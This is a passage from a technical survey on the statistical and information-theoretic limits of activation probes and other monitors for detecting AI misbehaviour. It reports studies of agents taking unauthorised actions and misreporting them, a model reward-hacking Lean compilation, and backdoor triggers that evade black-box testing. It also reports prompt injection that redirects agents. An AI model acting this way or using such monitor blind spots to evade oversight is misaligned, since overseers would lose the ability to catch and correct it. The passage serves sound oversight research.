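Estimates of s are inflated in the same way. Hai and Li estimated s on synthetic data with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no difference between the classes. The ordinary estimate was 3.24, close to the √(4d/n) = 3.2 that noise alone should produce. They then estimated Δ separately on two halves of the data and combined the results, so that the independent errors cancelled on average. This lowered the estimate to 0.50.

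### What an unknown covariance adds

If the researcher must also estimate Σ, Wang and Jiang show that the number inside Φ is multiplied by √(1 − d/n). At s = 4, d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, the error is 3.4% when Σ is known and 22% when it is estimated. The method fails when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

Partial whitening, which regularises the covariance by adding λI, recovers most of this loss. In the same example, λ = 1 reduces the error from 22% to 4.5%, and larger values bring it closer to 3.4%, the error of the plain difference of means.

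When the noise is equal in every direction, more regularisation is always better. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) proves the same for least-squares classifiers. It also describes an exception: using no regularisation can be best when one direction has much more variance than the others and there are many more dimensions than examples. According to *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023), infinite regularisation is optimal for two Gaussian classes of equal size, but a finite amount is optimal when the sizes differ.

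Switching to another loss function doesn't avoid the problem. Mai and Liao (2019) find in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* that squared error is the best choice for Gaussian classes in high dimensions, whatever the number of examples, so logistic regression has no advantage there.

Real activations don't have equal noise in every direction, and this can make the problem much easier. For a general Σ, Wang and Jiang give the error of the plain difference of means as

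error ≈ Φ(−‖Δ‖² / (2√(ΔᵀΣΔ + 4·tr(Σ²)/n))),

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along Σ's principal directions. With identity covariance this sum equals d. Suppose instead that 100 directions have variance 1 and contain all of Δ, while the other 3,996 have variance 0.01. The sum is then about 100, and the error at s = 4 and n = 200 falls from 21% to 3%.

The reverse can also happen. A single irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 10 adds 10,000 to the sum, more than 4,095 ordinary directions add combined. Whitening or partial whitening would shrink that direction.

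### The worst case for any training method

A better method than the difference of means might need fewer examples, but there is a limit to how few. Hai and Li prove that for every training method, and every number of training examples n above some multiple of d, there is a pair of Gaussian classes on which the expected error exceeds the optimum by at least c√(d/n), for some constant c. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the data occupy, which can be far smaller than the number of coordinates.

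In the proof, each coordinate of Δ is either +s/√d or −s/√d, so Δ has 2^d possible directions and each coordinate has only a small share of the total signal. With s = ½√(d/n), the n examples leave each sign uncertain, and any method gets a fixed fraction of the signs wrong on average. Each wrong sign adds an error proportional to s/d, so the total error over d coordinates is proportional to s, and therefore to √(d/n).

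The constant in the proof is about 0.006, so the theorem is useful for its rate, not as an estimate of actual error. In the worst case, even the Bayes-optimal monitor does little better than chance. With four examples per dimension, s is 0.25 and that monitor is wrong 45% of the time, so random guessing would add only five percentage points of error. When s is fixed and n is large, the excess error in the earlier formula shrinks like d/n, so doubling the data halves it. Under the worst-case rate, halving it takes four times as much data.

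Hai and Li estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 4 to 7 for their sentences about gender, race, religion and age. These low estimates are weak evidence that the problem is easy, because they built the sentences from templates and their estimator gave values up to 40% too low on synthetic data of known dimension. A lower bound also doesn't guarantee that training is easy when d is small, because noise outside those few dimensions still enters the probe's score.

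Scarce data hurts flexible probes more than linear ones because flexible probes have more to estimate. In 72 comparisons with 300 examples each, the median AUC difference from the linear probe was 0.068 lower for the kernel probe and 0.015 lower for the small neural network. The small network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four comparisons. Three of those were on BERT, the model whose linear probes fell furthest short of the predicted maximum.

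### How many test cases a null result needs

Suppose a researcher has a trained probe and measures its AUC on held-out cases. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the measured AUC has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12n₊n₋)),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test cases. For n cases split equally, σ₀ is close to 1/√(3n).

A probe passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate when its measured AUC exceeds ½ + 1.645σ₀. To pass 80% of the time (80% power), it needs a true AUC about 0.84σ₀ above that threshold. In general, the true AUC must exceed ½ by (z₁ + z₂)σ₀, where z₁ depends on the false-positive rate and z₂ on the power. At 5% false positives and 80% power, the probe needs a true AUC of 0.545 with 1,000 test cases and 0.64 with 100. Detecting a true AUC of 0.60 takes about 200 cases, 0.55 takes about 820, and 0.52 takes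 about 5,200.

The rarer class determines the precision. With 10 positive cases and 10,000 negative ones, σ₀ is 0.09, and the true AUC must be at least about 0.73 for the test to reliably distinguish it from chance.

Hai and Li combine this calculation with dilution, where only a fraction α of cases carry the signal. When α and s are small, the best AUC exceeds ½ by about αs/(2√π). Setting this equal to (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n) and solving for α gives the smallest detectable fraction:

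α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n).

With 1,000 test cases, s = 2, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, α* is about 8%, or about 9% by the exact dilution formula. Below that, an auditor should often expect a null result even if the signal exists and the probe has the best possible weights. Increasing s helps only up to a point, because neutral cases still add noise to the AUC. Even with perfect separation, α must be at least about 4.6%.

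Hai and Li describe this threshold as a limit on any audit, but their derivation covers only audits that use AUC. Suppose 2% of cases carry a signal that separates them perfectly, so that 10 of 500 positive cases have the highest scores and 10 of 500 negative cases have the lowest. The AUC is about 0.52, well short of significance. But by chance, the top 10 would all be positive and the bottom 10 all negative only about one time in a million, so an auditor who had planned to check the extremes would easily detect the signal.

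A trained probe needs a stronger signal than the formula predicts, because it also has estimation noise. In synthetic experiments, probes reached 50% power only when α was 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical value.

### Testing the test on pure noise

The formula for σ₀ assumes a fixed probe and one separate test set. Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every case has a score from a probe that did not train on it. They may repeat this with several random divisions.

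Hai and Li checked how this affects the false-positive rate. They replaced the activations with random numbers, so that any detection was false, and ran their full procedure with five random divisions. They tried 12 combinations of dimension, sample size and α, with 400 or 1,000 repetitions of each. One combination was deliberately invalid because it drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, which created duplicates.

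| Standard deviation assumed in the test | False-positive rate, 11 valid combinations | With duplicated sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ₀/√5 | 0.22–0.32 | 0.37 |
| σ₀ | 0.07–0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.4σ₀ | 0.02–0.04 | 0.12 |

The intended rate was 0.05. Dividing by √5 would be correct only if the five divisions of the data were independent experiments, but they all reuse the same examples. Even the undivided σ₀ is too small, because probes trained on overlapping data make related errors, which raised the true standard deviation by 17–31% in the valid combinations.

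Hai and Li therefore multiplied σ₀ by 1.4, which requires almost twice as many test cases for the same power. In their sweep over α in real models, this removed 14 apparent detections and left 162. A single held-out test set would have made the correction unnecessary. Neither method protects against the false detections that come from running many tests. With 24 uncorrected tests on noise, the probability of at least one false detection was between 0.83 and 0.95.

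### Training with only a few positive examples

For rare behaviour such as deliberate deception, a developer might have thousands of harmless examples and fewer than ten harmful ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra harmless examples help. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. For each number of positive examples, they compared a balanced training set with one that had 1,750 negative examples for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

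With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, AUC rose by only 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty.

The Gaussian formula also predicts a limited gain from adding negatives. With unequal classes, the noise term 4d/n becomes d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Starting from a balanced set, even unlimited negatives would only remove the second fraction and halve the noise, which is no better than doubling both classes. For s = 4 and d = 4,096, going from 5 negatives to 1,750 with 5 positives raises the predicted AUC from 0.61 to 0.65, similar to the measured gain. With 100 positives, the formula predicts a rise from 0.87 to 0.93, but Tyagi and Heimersheim found almost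 no gain. Their tasks must have been easier than this example, either because s was larger or because the noise was concentrated in fewer directions.

Unequal class sizes also make the midpoint threshold inaccurate. Noise adds about d/n to the squared length of a mean estimated from n examples in d dimensions, so the threshold shifts by (d/2)(1/n₊ − 1/n₋). With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives in 4,096 dimensions, it rises by 408. At s = 4, the average positive score is 8 above the correct threshold, with a standard deviation of 29, so the probe would never raise an alarm, although its AUC would be unaffected. Wang and Jiang derive a correction, but a developer with plenty of harmless examples can set the threshold on held-out ones instead.

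Tyagi and Heimersheim asked GPT-4o-mini to write synthetic positives, which were new spam emails based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance got worse at 10 or 20 times the original number, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

This is encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The benefit of extra negatives largely disappeared when they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 percentage points.

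### Covering different kinds of case

The number of examples also doesn't measure how varied they are. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes trained on 10 to 590 of them. Each of the 14 test sets represented a different kind of conversation. One instruction-following set involved refusing a harmless request, and another involved repeating an old answer after the user had supplied a new document.

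Checkervarty fitted a curve to AUC against the number of examples and recorded the half-gain size, the number at which the curve has made half of its total improvement. The main results on generated data were:

| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction-following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median half-gain size over all curves | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Half-gain size using only the test set's own kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
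| Mixed examples needed to match one of the right kind | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| AUC after training on one kind and testing on others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUC lost by cutting 590 examples to 80 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.08–0.21 |

So each kind of instruction failure is about as easy to learn as each kind of high-stakes situation. The difference is that training on one kind of instruction failure does little to help the probe detect the others. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale) to this lack of transfer, and 66% when the training examples are real conversations.

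Checkervarty found that the mean differences for the kinds were equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts, so the angles between them don't explain why transfer differed. Under the Gaussian model, differences in s could explain it. If the cosine between two mean differences is 0.15, a perfectly estimated probe for one kind has a separation of 0.15s on the other. That gives an AUC of 0.98 at s = 20 but only 0.80 at s = 8. Checkervarty didn't measure s, so this remains a guess.

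The small numbers in the table exclude a separate set of 290 to 1,908 real labelled conversations, from the same sources as the test sets, used to decide when to stop training each probe. The half-gain sizes are also imprecise, with uncertainty spanning more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves. The ordering of the concepts is better supported, since it held for real conversations and on three smaller models, although no instruction-following probe worked on one of those models.

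More generated data would not have closed the whole gap either. With 590 examples, instruction-following probes reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.93, depending on which model wrote the conversations, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the test distribution. Training on real examples of the right kind brought the AUC to at least 0.99 on every test set, while with generated examples of the right kind it levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96.

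Half-gain sizes of about 10 are surprisingly small for activations with thousands of coordinates. They are consistent with the jailbreak detector described earlier, which needed only 5 to 15 examples of multi-turn attacks. With identity covariance and 4,096 dimensions, reaching an AUC of 0.75 from ten examples requires a separation s of about 6. This is plausible, since Hai and Li measured values between 3 and 14 on paraphrased sentences. Noise concentrated in a few directions would also make half-gain sizes small, and a learning curve alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

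## Proofs that bind every monitor: when the information is not there

When the observation doesn't contain the answer, more examples or a more flexible probe won't help. Several proofs identify such cases, and they apply to every monitor, whatever its size or training.

### Processing cannot add information

The mutual information I(Y; O) between a label Y and an observation O is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning O. The conditional version, I(Y; A | O), is the further reduction from learning A when O is already known. The total from learning both is the same in either order:

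I(Y; O) + I(Y; A | O) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; O | A).

Suppose a fixed function computes A from O. Anyone who knows O can then work out A, so I(Y; A | O) = 0 and

I(Y; O) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; O | A).

The last term is the amount of information about Y lost in processing. It is never negative, so A cannot contain more information about Y than O does, which proves the data-processing inequality.

The loss depends on which observations the function merges. When half of all cases are harmful, the activation of the four-value network has 0.22 bits of information about harm. If the next layer merges value 1 with 4 and value 2 with 3, 0.19 bits remain and the best balanced accuracy is still 75%. If it instead merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, only 0.03 bits remain and the best balanced accuracy falls to 60%. No later layer or probe can recover the lost information from the merged values.

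In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues applied the inequality to language models' representations of words in context. A representation cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence it came from. If every sentence has a different representation, the representation contains exactly as much information as the sentence, even if the network is untrained. They concluded that researchers estimating this information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

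Gao calls I(Y; A | O) = 0 an information ceiling. When it holds, a probe that outperforms a text classifier has only made better use of information available to both monitors. That can be valuable, but as Gao notes, it is not evidence of privileged access to a hidden intention.

### When the text monitor lacks part of the input

Suppose the text monitor sees O but not some other input M, and the network computes A from both. Once O is known, A depends only on M, so the data-processing inequality gives

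I(Y; A | O) ≤ I(Y; M | O).

Activations can give a monitor at most the information that the missing input would have given it. For example, suppose that in half of all sessions a hidden system prompt tells an agent to sabotage its code, and the conversation looks the same either way until the agent writes the code. Until then, a monitor that sees only the conversation has an AUC of 0.5. A probe on the activations could have an AUC of 1, but so could a monitor that received the system prompt as text.

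*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves a limit on how much seeing the chain of thought can improve a monitor's accuracy. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, and Y the property the monitor predicts. The best monitor that sees both X and Z is more accurate than the best monitor that sees only X by at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)), with information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The same argument works for any extra observation, so adding activations A to the prompt and chain of thought improves the best monitor's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y; A | X, Z)).

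The published bound can be halved. Learning the activations A can raise the probability of the most likely label by at most the total variation distance between the label's distributions before and after. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The average KL is I(Y; A | X, Z), so the average gain in accuracy is at most √(½·I(Y; A | X, Z)). For example, if activations raise the best accuracy on a balanced yes/no label from 50% to 60%, they supply about 0.02 nats of information. The published bound then allows a gain of 20 points, and the tighter one allows 10, which is the actual gain.

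This information is zero when the text and known weights determine the activations, so a real gap requires some difference in what the two monitors receive. A difference in timing is easy to overlook. If a probe reads activations while the model writes its final answer, those activations depend on the answer, which a monitor of the chain of thought hasn't received. A text monitor that also received the answer would have the same information.

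The paper also assumes that the label, such as whether code cheats its tests, depends only on the prompt and the final output. It leaves open whether its analysis covers properties of the model's internal process, such as whether the model is aware that it is being tested. The information ceiling does cover these properties when the tokens and weights determine the process.

Monitors in use can be much worse than ideal ones. In one of the paper's experiments, Gemma-4-12B was trained to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, with a reward for any output that compiled. By the end of training, 83% of its outputs compiled without capturing the statement. A language model that read the chain of thought judged 17% of cases correctly. An ideal monitor would have been right at least 83% of the time, because it is at least as accurate as a rule that always raises an alarm.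 At least 66 percentage points of the shortfall therefore came from the monitor and not from missing information.

### Before the deciding fact appears

Sometimes neither the text nor the activations contain the information. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram studied this in *The Agent Knew* (2026), using matched pairs of tasks for AI agents that use simulated tools. The two versions of a task differ in one fact, which determines whether a critical action is authorised. In one task, the agent has to reduce a cloud-computing bill. In the unauthorised version, the record for a server cluster shows that another team has reserved it for a customer demo and that stopping it is not allowed.

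The paper's observability bound covers every step before this fact appears. Both versions start with the same context. If the contexts have the same distribution up to some step, the agent chooses its next action with the same probabilities in both. The environment then returns the same response, because the deciding fact has not appeared. So the contexts still have the same distribution after that step and, by induction, at every step until the fact appears.

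Any score computed from the context, including one computed from activations, then has the same distribution in both versions. A random score from one version is equally likely to fall above or below a random score from the other, so the AUC is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every observation.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested this on the language models Gemma-4, gpt-oss, Qwen3.8 and Muse-Glimmer. The AUC was 0.48 to 0.51 for unauthorised actions taken before the fact appeared and 0.77 to 0.95 for those taken afterwards.

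The bound applies only to telling the two versions apart. A monitor might still predict that an agent will act without checking, but it would raise just as many alarms when the action turned out to be authorised. The bound also helps check the experiment, since an AUC clearly above 0.5 before the fact appears means that something else is leaking the answer. Fayyazi and colleagues report that the random seeds used for sampling were decodable, a problem they fixed by hashing and balancing the seeds.

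Looking up the fact can help at this stage, but a better detector cannot. In a live test with gpt-oss, a system that combined a detector with a lookup reduced violations from 13.7% to 4.2%, although task success fell by 4.6 percentage points.

In a test on airline customer service, gpt-oss mostly broke the rules because it hadn't checked them. An activation monitor that tried to redirect suspicious actions did not reduce violations, which occurred in 14.2% of episodes without it and 15.0% with it. In a related test, three agents took over transcripts at a point where another model had broken the rules. They repeated the violation in 40%, 15% and 6% of their 99 cases each. When the transcript also contained a truthful answer that the action was not allowed, the three agents committed a total of one violation across 297 cases.

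### After the deciding fact appears

Once the fact is in the context, detection depends on how well the monitor extracts it. A detector on Gemma-4's activations had an AUC of 0.96. One on gpt-oss's activations had an AUC of 0.78, but a placebo control reached 0.76, so the score is almost no evidence that the detector detected the fact. When Qwen3.8 read gpt-oss's transcripts, a detector on Qwen3.8's activations had an AUC of 0.86, which was 0.28 above its placebo. The transcripts therefore contained information that the detector on gpt-oss's activations had missed.

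gpt-oss's activations did distinguish violations from authorised uses of the same critical action, at least just after the agent's reasoning and before its tool call. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a linear readout on activations from that point, including the authorised uses as negative examples. It caught 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the agent, and flagged 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions. A separate probe for the deciding fact had succeeded in only 3% of gpt-oss's violations, compared with 69% to 94% for the other agents. The readout's success indicates that the earlier failures came from the probes or from where they read the activations.

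The readout was a partly whitened difference of means, averaged over five layers between 50% and 90% of the network's depth. The table compares its AUC with those of a word-frequency classifier trained on the transcript and of a language model with no special training that read both the transcript and the agent's reasoning.

| Moment and comparison | Linear readout | Trained text classifier | Language-model monitor |
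| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after the fact appears | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | not given |
| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 | not given |
| Before the tool call, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before the tool call, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |

The scores in the first row are low partly because the agent has not yet decided what to do. Language models choose each token at random from a probability distribution, and no monitor can predict random choices that haven't happened yet. The best possible AUC is therefore below 1 at this point, though nobody knows by how much. The two text monitors did better than the readout at separating unauthorised actions from authorised ones, where the permission was written in the context. The readout did better at separating unauthorised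 actions from other actions, but this cannot be because it had more information.

A second readout predicted whether the agent's final report would misrepresent what it had done. Its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the trained text classifier. When the agent was instructed to keep permissions out of its reasoning, the readout's AUC was 0.81 and the language-model monitor's was 0.65. The trained text classifier's was 0.78, and chance could explain the difference between it and the readout. The agent complied with the instruction, but the transcript still contained its actions and the tools' replies.

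Fayyazi and colleagues then added a vector to the activations whenever the first readout raised an alarm, to steer the agent away from the action. Doing this once, at the point of decision, reduced Gemma-4's violations from 41% to 5.5%, but the agent went on to commit 70% of the prevented violations later in the episode. Checking every action, and asking a simulated approver after the first alarm, reduced violations over the whole episode from 70% to 9%. For gpt-oss, the same policy reduced them only from 78% to 60%.

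The readout failed at first on a different benchmark, where attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. With a threshold set for 10% false alarms, it flagged only 7% of the actions that gpt-oss took on the attacker's behalf. The agent had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, so it apparently treated the actions as authorised. After refitting on 29 tasks from the new benchmark, the same kind of readout flagged 89%, so the activations had contained the information needed to detect these actions.

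### What the probe receives

A probe usually receives only one vector from the network, or an average of several. Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes an observer by the groups of inputs it cannot tell apart. Anything the observer computes must be the same for every input in a group. If two prompts produce the same vector at the chosen layer and token, every probe on that vector gives them the same score. Mahran points out that the network may still distinguish them.

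The order of events is easy to lose in this way, and it can matter. In the 1,081 violations that Fayyazi and colleagues studied, agents that asked for permission after acting later misreported what they had done 70% of the time, compared with 8% for the others.

Suppose a toy network reads three tokens, either "ask, act, report" or "act, ask, report". At layer 1, the activation for "ask" is (1, 0, 0), for "act" (0, 1, 0) and for "report" (0, 0, 1). At layer 2, an attention module adds the first token's vector to the last token's. At layer 3, a feed-forward network removes that added vector.

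| What the probe reads | Ask first | Act first | Best AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, first token | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Layer 1, last token | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, average of all tokens | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, last token | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Layer 2, average of all tokens | (⅔, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) | 1 |
| Layer 3, last token | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

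The last token's vector carries more information at layer 2 than at layer 1. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the layer 2 vector depends on all of layer 1, including the first token. The table also shows that averaging the vectors destroys the order only if the vectors don't encode it.

Averaging can also weaken a signal without removing it. Suppose 4 of 1,000 tokens each carry a signal of two standard deviations, and all tokens have independent Gaussian noise with the same variance. The average of those four tokens has a separation s of 4 and an AUC of 0.998. Averaging all 1,000 reduces s to 4 × 2/√1,000 ≈ 0.25 and the AUC to 0.57. No probe on that average can do better, however many examples it trains on.

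Testing vectors one at a time can miss information that is spread across them. If the two numbers in the exclusive-or pattern come from different tokens, either one alone gives an AUC of 0.5, although the two together allow accurate detection. Mahran proves that adding a monitor improves a group of monitors only if it separates inputs that none of the others can. A probe on a second token can do this. Another probe on the same vector may bring detection closer to the limit for that vector, but it can't raise the limit.

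### When testing never triggers the behaviour

The same reasoning shows a limit on tests before deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves differently only on certain trigger inputs, where it causes L more harm on average than on ordinary ones. Trigger inputs make up a share ε of the test inputs but a larger share δ of the inputs in deployment. An evaluator draws m test inputs, sees only the model's outputs, and estimates the average harm in deployment.

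Compare this model with a safe one that gives the same outputs on all other inputs. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the evaluator never draws a trigger, so the two models look identical and the evaluator must give the same estimate for both. Their true average harms differ by δL, so the errors for the two models add up to at least δL. Averaged over the two models, the expected error is therefore at least

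½δL(1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava's theorem has ¼ in place of ½, because its proof uses a looser general lemma. With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 20%, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, the expected error is at least 9 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of drawing at least one trigger.

An evaluator who can choose the inputs faces a much weaker limit. Srivastava selects the triggers with a random function, so that each new input has probability ε of being a trigger, and proves a minimum error of ¼εL(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points in the example. Little harm is at stake because randomly chosen triggers make up a share ε of every distribution on average, including the one in deployment. To make triggers common in deployment yet hard to find in testing, Srivastava relies on a cryptographic secret known only in deployment. No efficient evaluator without the secret can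 then distinguish the two models with more than a negligible advantage, but this limit comes from computing power rather than missing information.

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a positive result for a white-box evaluator, who can look inside the model. Let γ be the probe's true-positive rate plus its true-negative rate, minus 1. To estimate the average harm within ε_R, with probability of failure at most η, it is enough to have

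m ≥ 18·ln(12/η) / (γ²ε_R²)

samples. For γ = 0.8 and ε_R = η = 0.05, this is about 62,000.

The comparison is unfair because this evaluator can also draw inputs from deployment. Anyone with that access who can score the harm of each output could average the scores without looking inside the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value, ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²) samples, or about 740, are enough. So the theorem doesn't show that looking inside the model helps. It might still help, even without any deployment inputs, because the two models only have to match in their outputs on ordinary inputs, and their weights and activations can differ.

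## Information that is present but cannot be read: usable information and computational hardness

Suppose an army intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. If the key is short and the messages are long, usually only one key turns them into sensible text, so someone with unlimited time could try every key and read the opponent's plans. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages therefore contain nearly as much information about the plans as the originals do. In practice they are useless without the key. (A random key as long as the message is different, because the encrypted text then fits every possible message equally well and the information really is missing.)

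*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this puzzle to motivate a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. The ceilings proved so far hold for monitors with unlimited computing power. A probe may fall short of them because the information is present but too hard for the probe to extract.

### Usable information

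The measure describes a reader by V, the class of predictors the reader can use, such as all linear probes with a logistic output. Each predictor f takes an observation x, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every label. The V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that predictors in V can achieve, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average without the observation. V-information is the difference:

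I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

When V contains every function, V-information is Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the observation, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This requirement ensures that V-information is never negative.

Computation can increase the information that a linear probe can use. In the four-value network, harmful cases cluster at 1 and 4. If the next layer uses two ReLU units to compute the number's distance from 2.5, it maps 1 and 4 to one value and 2 and 3 to another, so a linear probe can separate the two pairs.

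| What the probe reads | Shannon information | V-information for linear probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number itself | 0.22 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Its distance from 2.5 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |

The extra layer destroys some of the information, but a linear probe can use about 13 times as much as it could before. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general.

Activations can therefore help a monitor that already has the full text. Let O be the text and A the activation computed from it. The Shannon conditional mutual information I(Y; A | O) is zero because O determines A, but its V-information counterpart, H_V(Y|O) − H_V(Y|O, A), can be positive. This difference measures how much the activation helps a monitor limited to the predictors in V. The advantage disappears if V is rich enough to rerun the network on the text.

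*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which compares the probability a predictor gives the true label with and without the observation. The value is negative when the observation lowers that probability, so it shows which cases a probe misreads. In the four-value network, the best logistic probe gives a harmful case with value 1 a 40% chance of being harmful, down from 50% without the observation, so the observation is worth −0.33 bits. The average over all cases is the 0.014 bits in the table.

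Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating V-information from N examples shrinks like 1/√N, provided that V isn't too flexible. That condition matters because they fit and score the predictor on the same data. If a linear probe overfits random, balanced labels, the estimate can be a full bit when the true value is zero. Scoring on held-out examples avoids this, and the resulting estimate is on average no higher than the true V-information.

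### What a probe's loss can mean

A probe's loss on new data splits exactly into a part that depends on the information present and a part that depends on the probe. Write p(t|r) for the true probability of label t given activation r, and q(t|r) for the probe's. The probe's average loss, or cross-entropy, is

−E[log q(T|R)] = −E[log p(T|R)] + E[log(p(T|R)/q(T|R))].

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy H(T|R), which equals H(T) − I(T; R). The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the probe's probabilities to the true ones. So

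cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q).

A high loss can therefore mean either that the activation contains little information about T (low I(T; R)) or that the probe fits badly (high KL(p‖q)). The logistic probe on the four-value network has a loss of 0.99 bits, which is 1 − 0.22 + 0.21. A perfect probe on an activation that contained only 0.01 bits about T would have the same loss, 1 − 0.01 + 0.

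Part of the KL term is the difference between H_V(T|R) and H(T|R), which is the form gap measured in bits. The rest is mostly the estimation gap.

KL(p‖q) is never negative, so a probe's loss can't fall below H(T) − I(T; R), however well the probe learns. A loss of 0.3 bits on a balanced binary label therefore shows that the activation contains at least 0.7 bits of information about the label, apart from sampling error in the test. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) uses the identity to argue that a low loss is ambiguous too, because it could come from an informative activation or from a probe that has learned the task well. This ambiguity affects comparisons between two activations, since the one with the lower loss may only be easier to fit, but it doesn't affect the lower bound on the information in a single activation.

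### Should probes be weak or strong?

Before this identity appeared, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether a successful probe shows that the network encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of 45 tags, which stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

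| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to prefer restricted probes, since the large network's extra 0.1 points might come from its greater capacity. Selectivity also changed their comparison of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

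Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead prefer the most accurate probe, because H(T) minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on I(T; R) and a lower loss tightens the bound. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

Their own experiment shows how hard this advice is to follow. For 11 languages, they compared the activations of BERT, an early transformer, with fastText vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. Yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText, even though each estimate used the best of 50 trained networks. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training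 data and conclude that the field needs a definition of "ease of extraction".

Making the probe larger doesn't guarantee that the estimate will settle either. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained decoders to reconstruct the input of a layer in an image network from that layer's output. They widened the decoder's hidden layer from 4 to 16 times the width of the network layer. Where the network layer had compressed its input, the share of variance recovered changed by at least 0.01 in more than half of the cases. They treat their figures for such layers as lower bounds.

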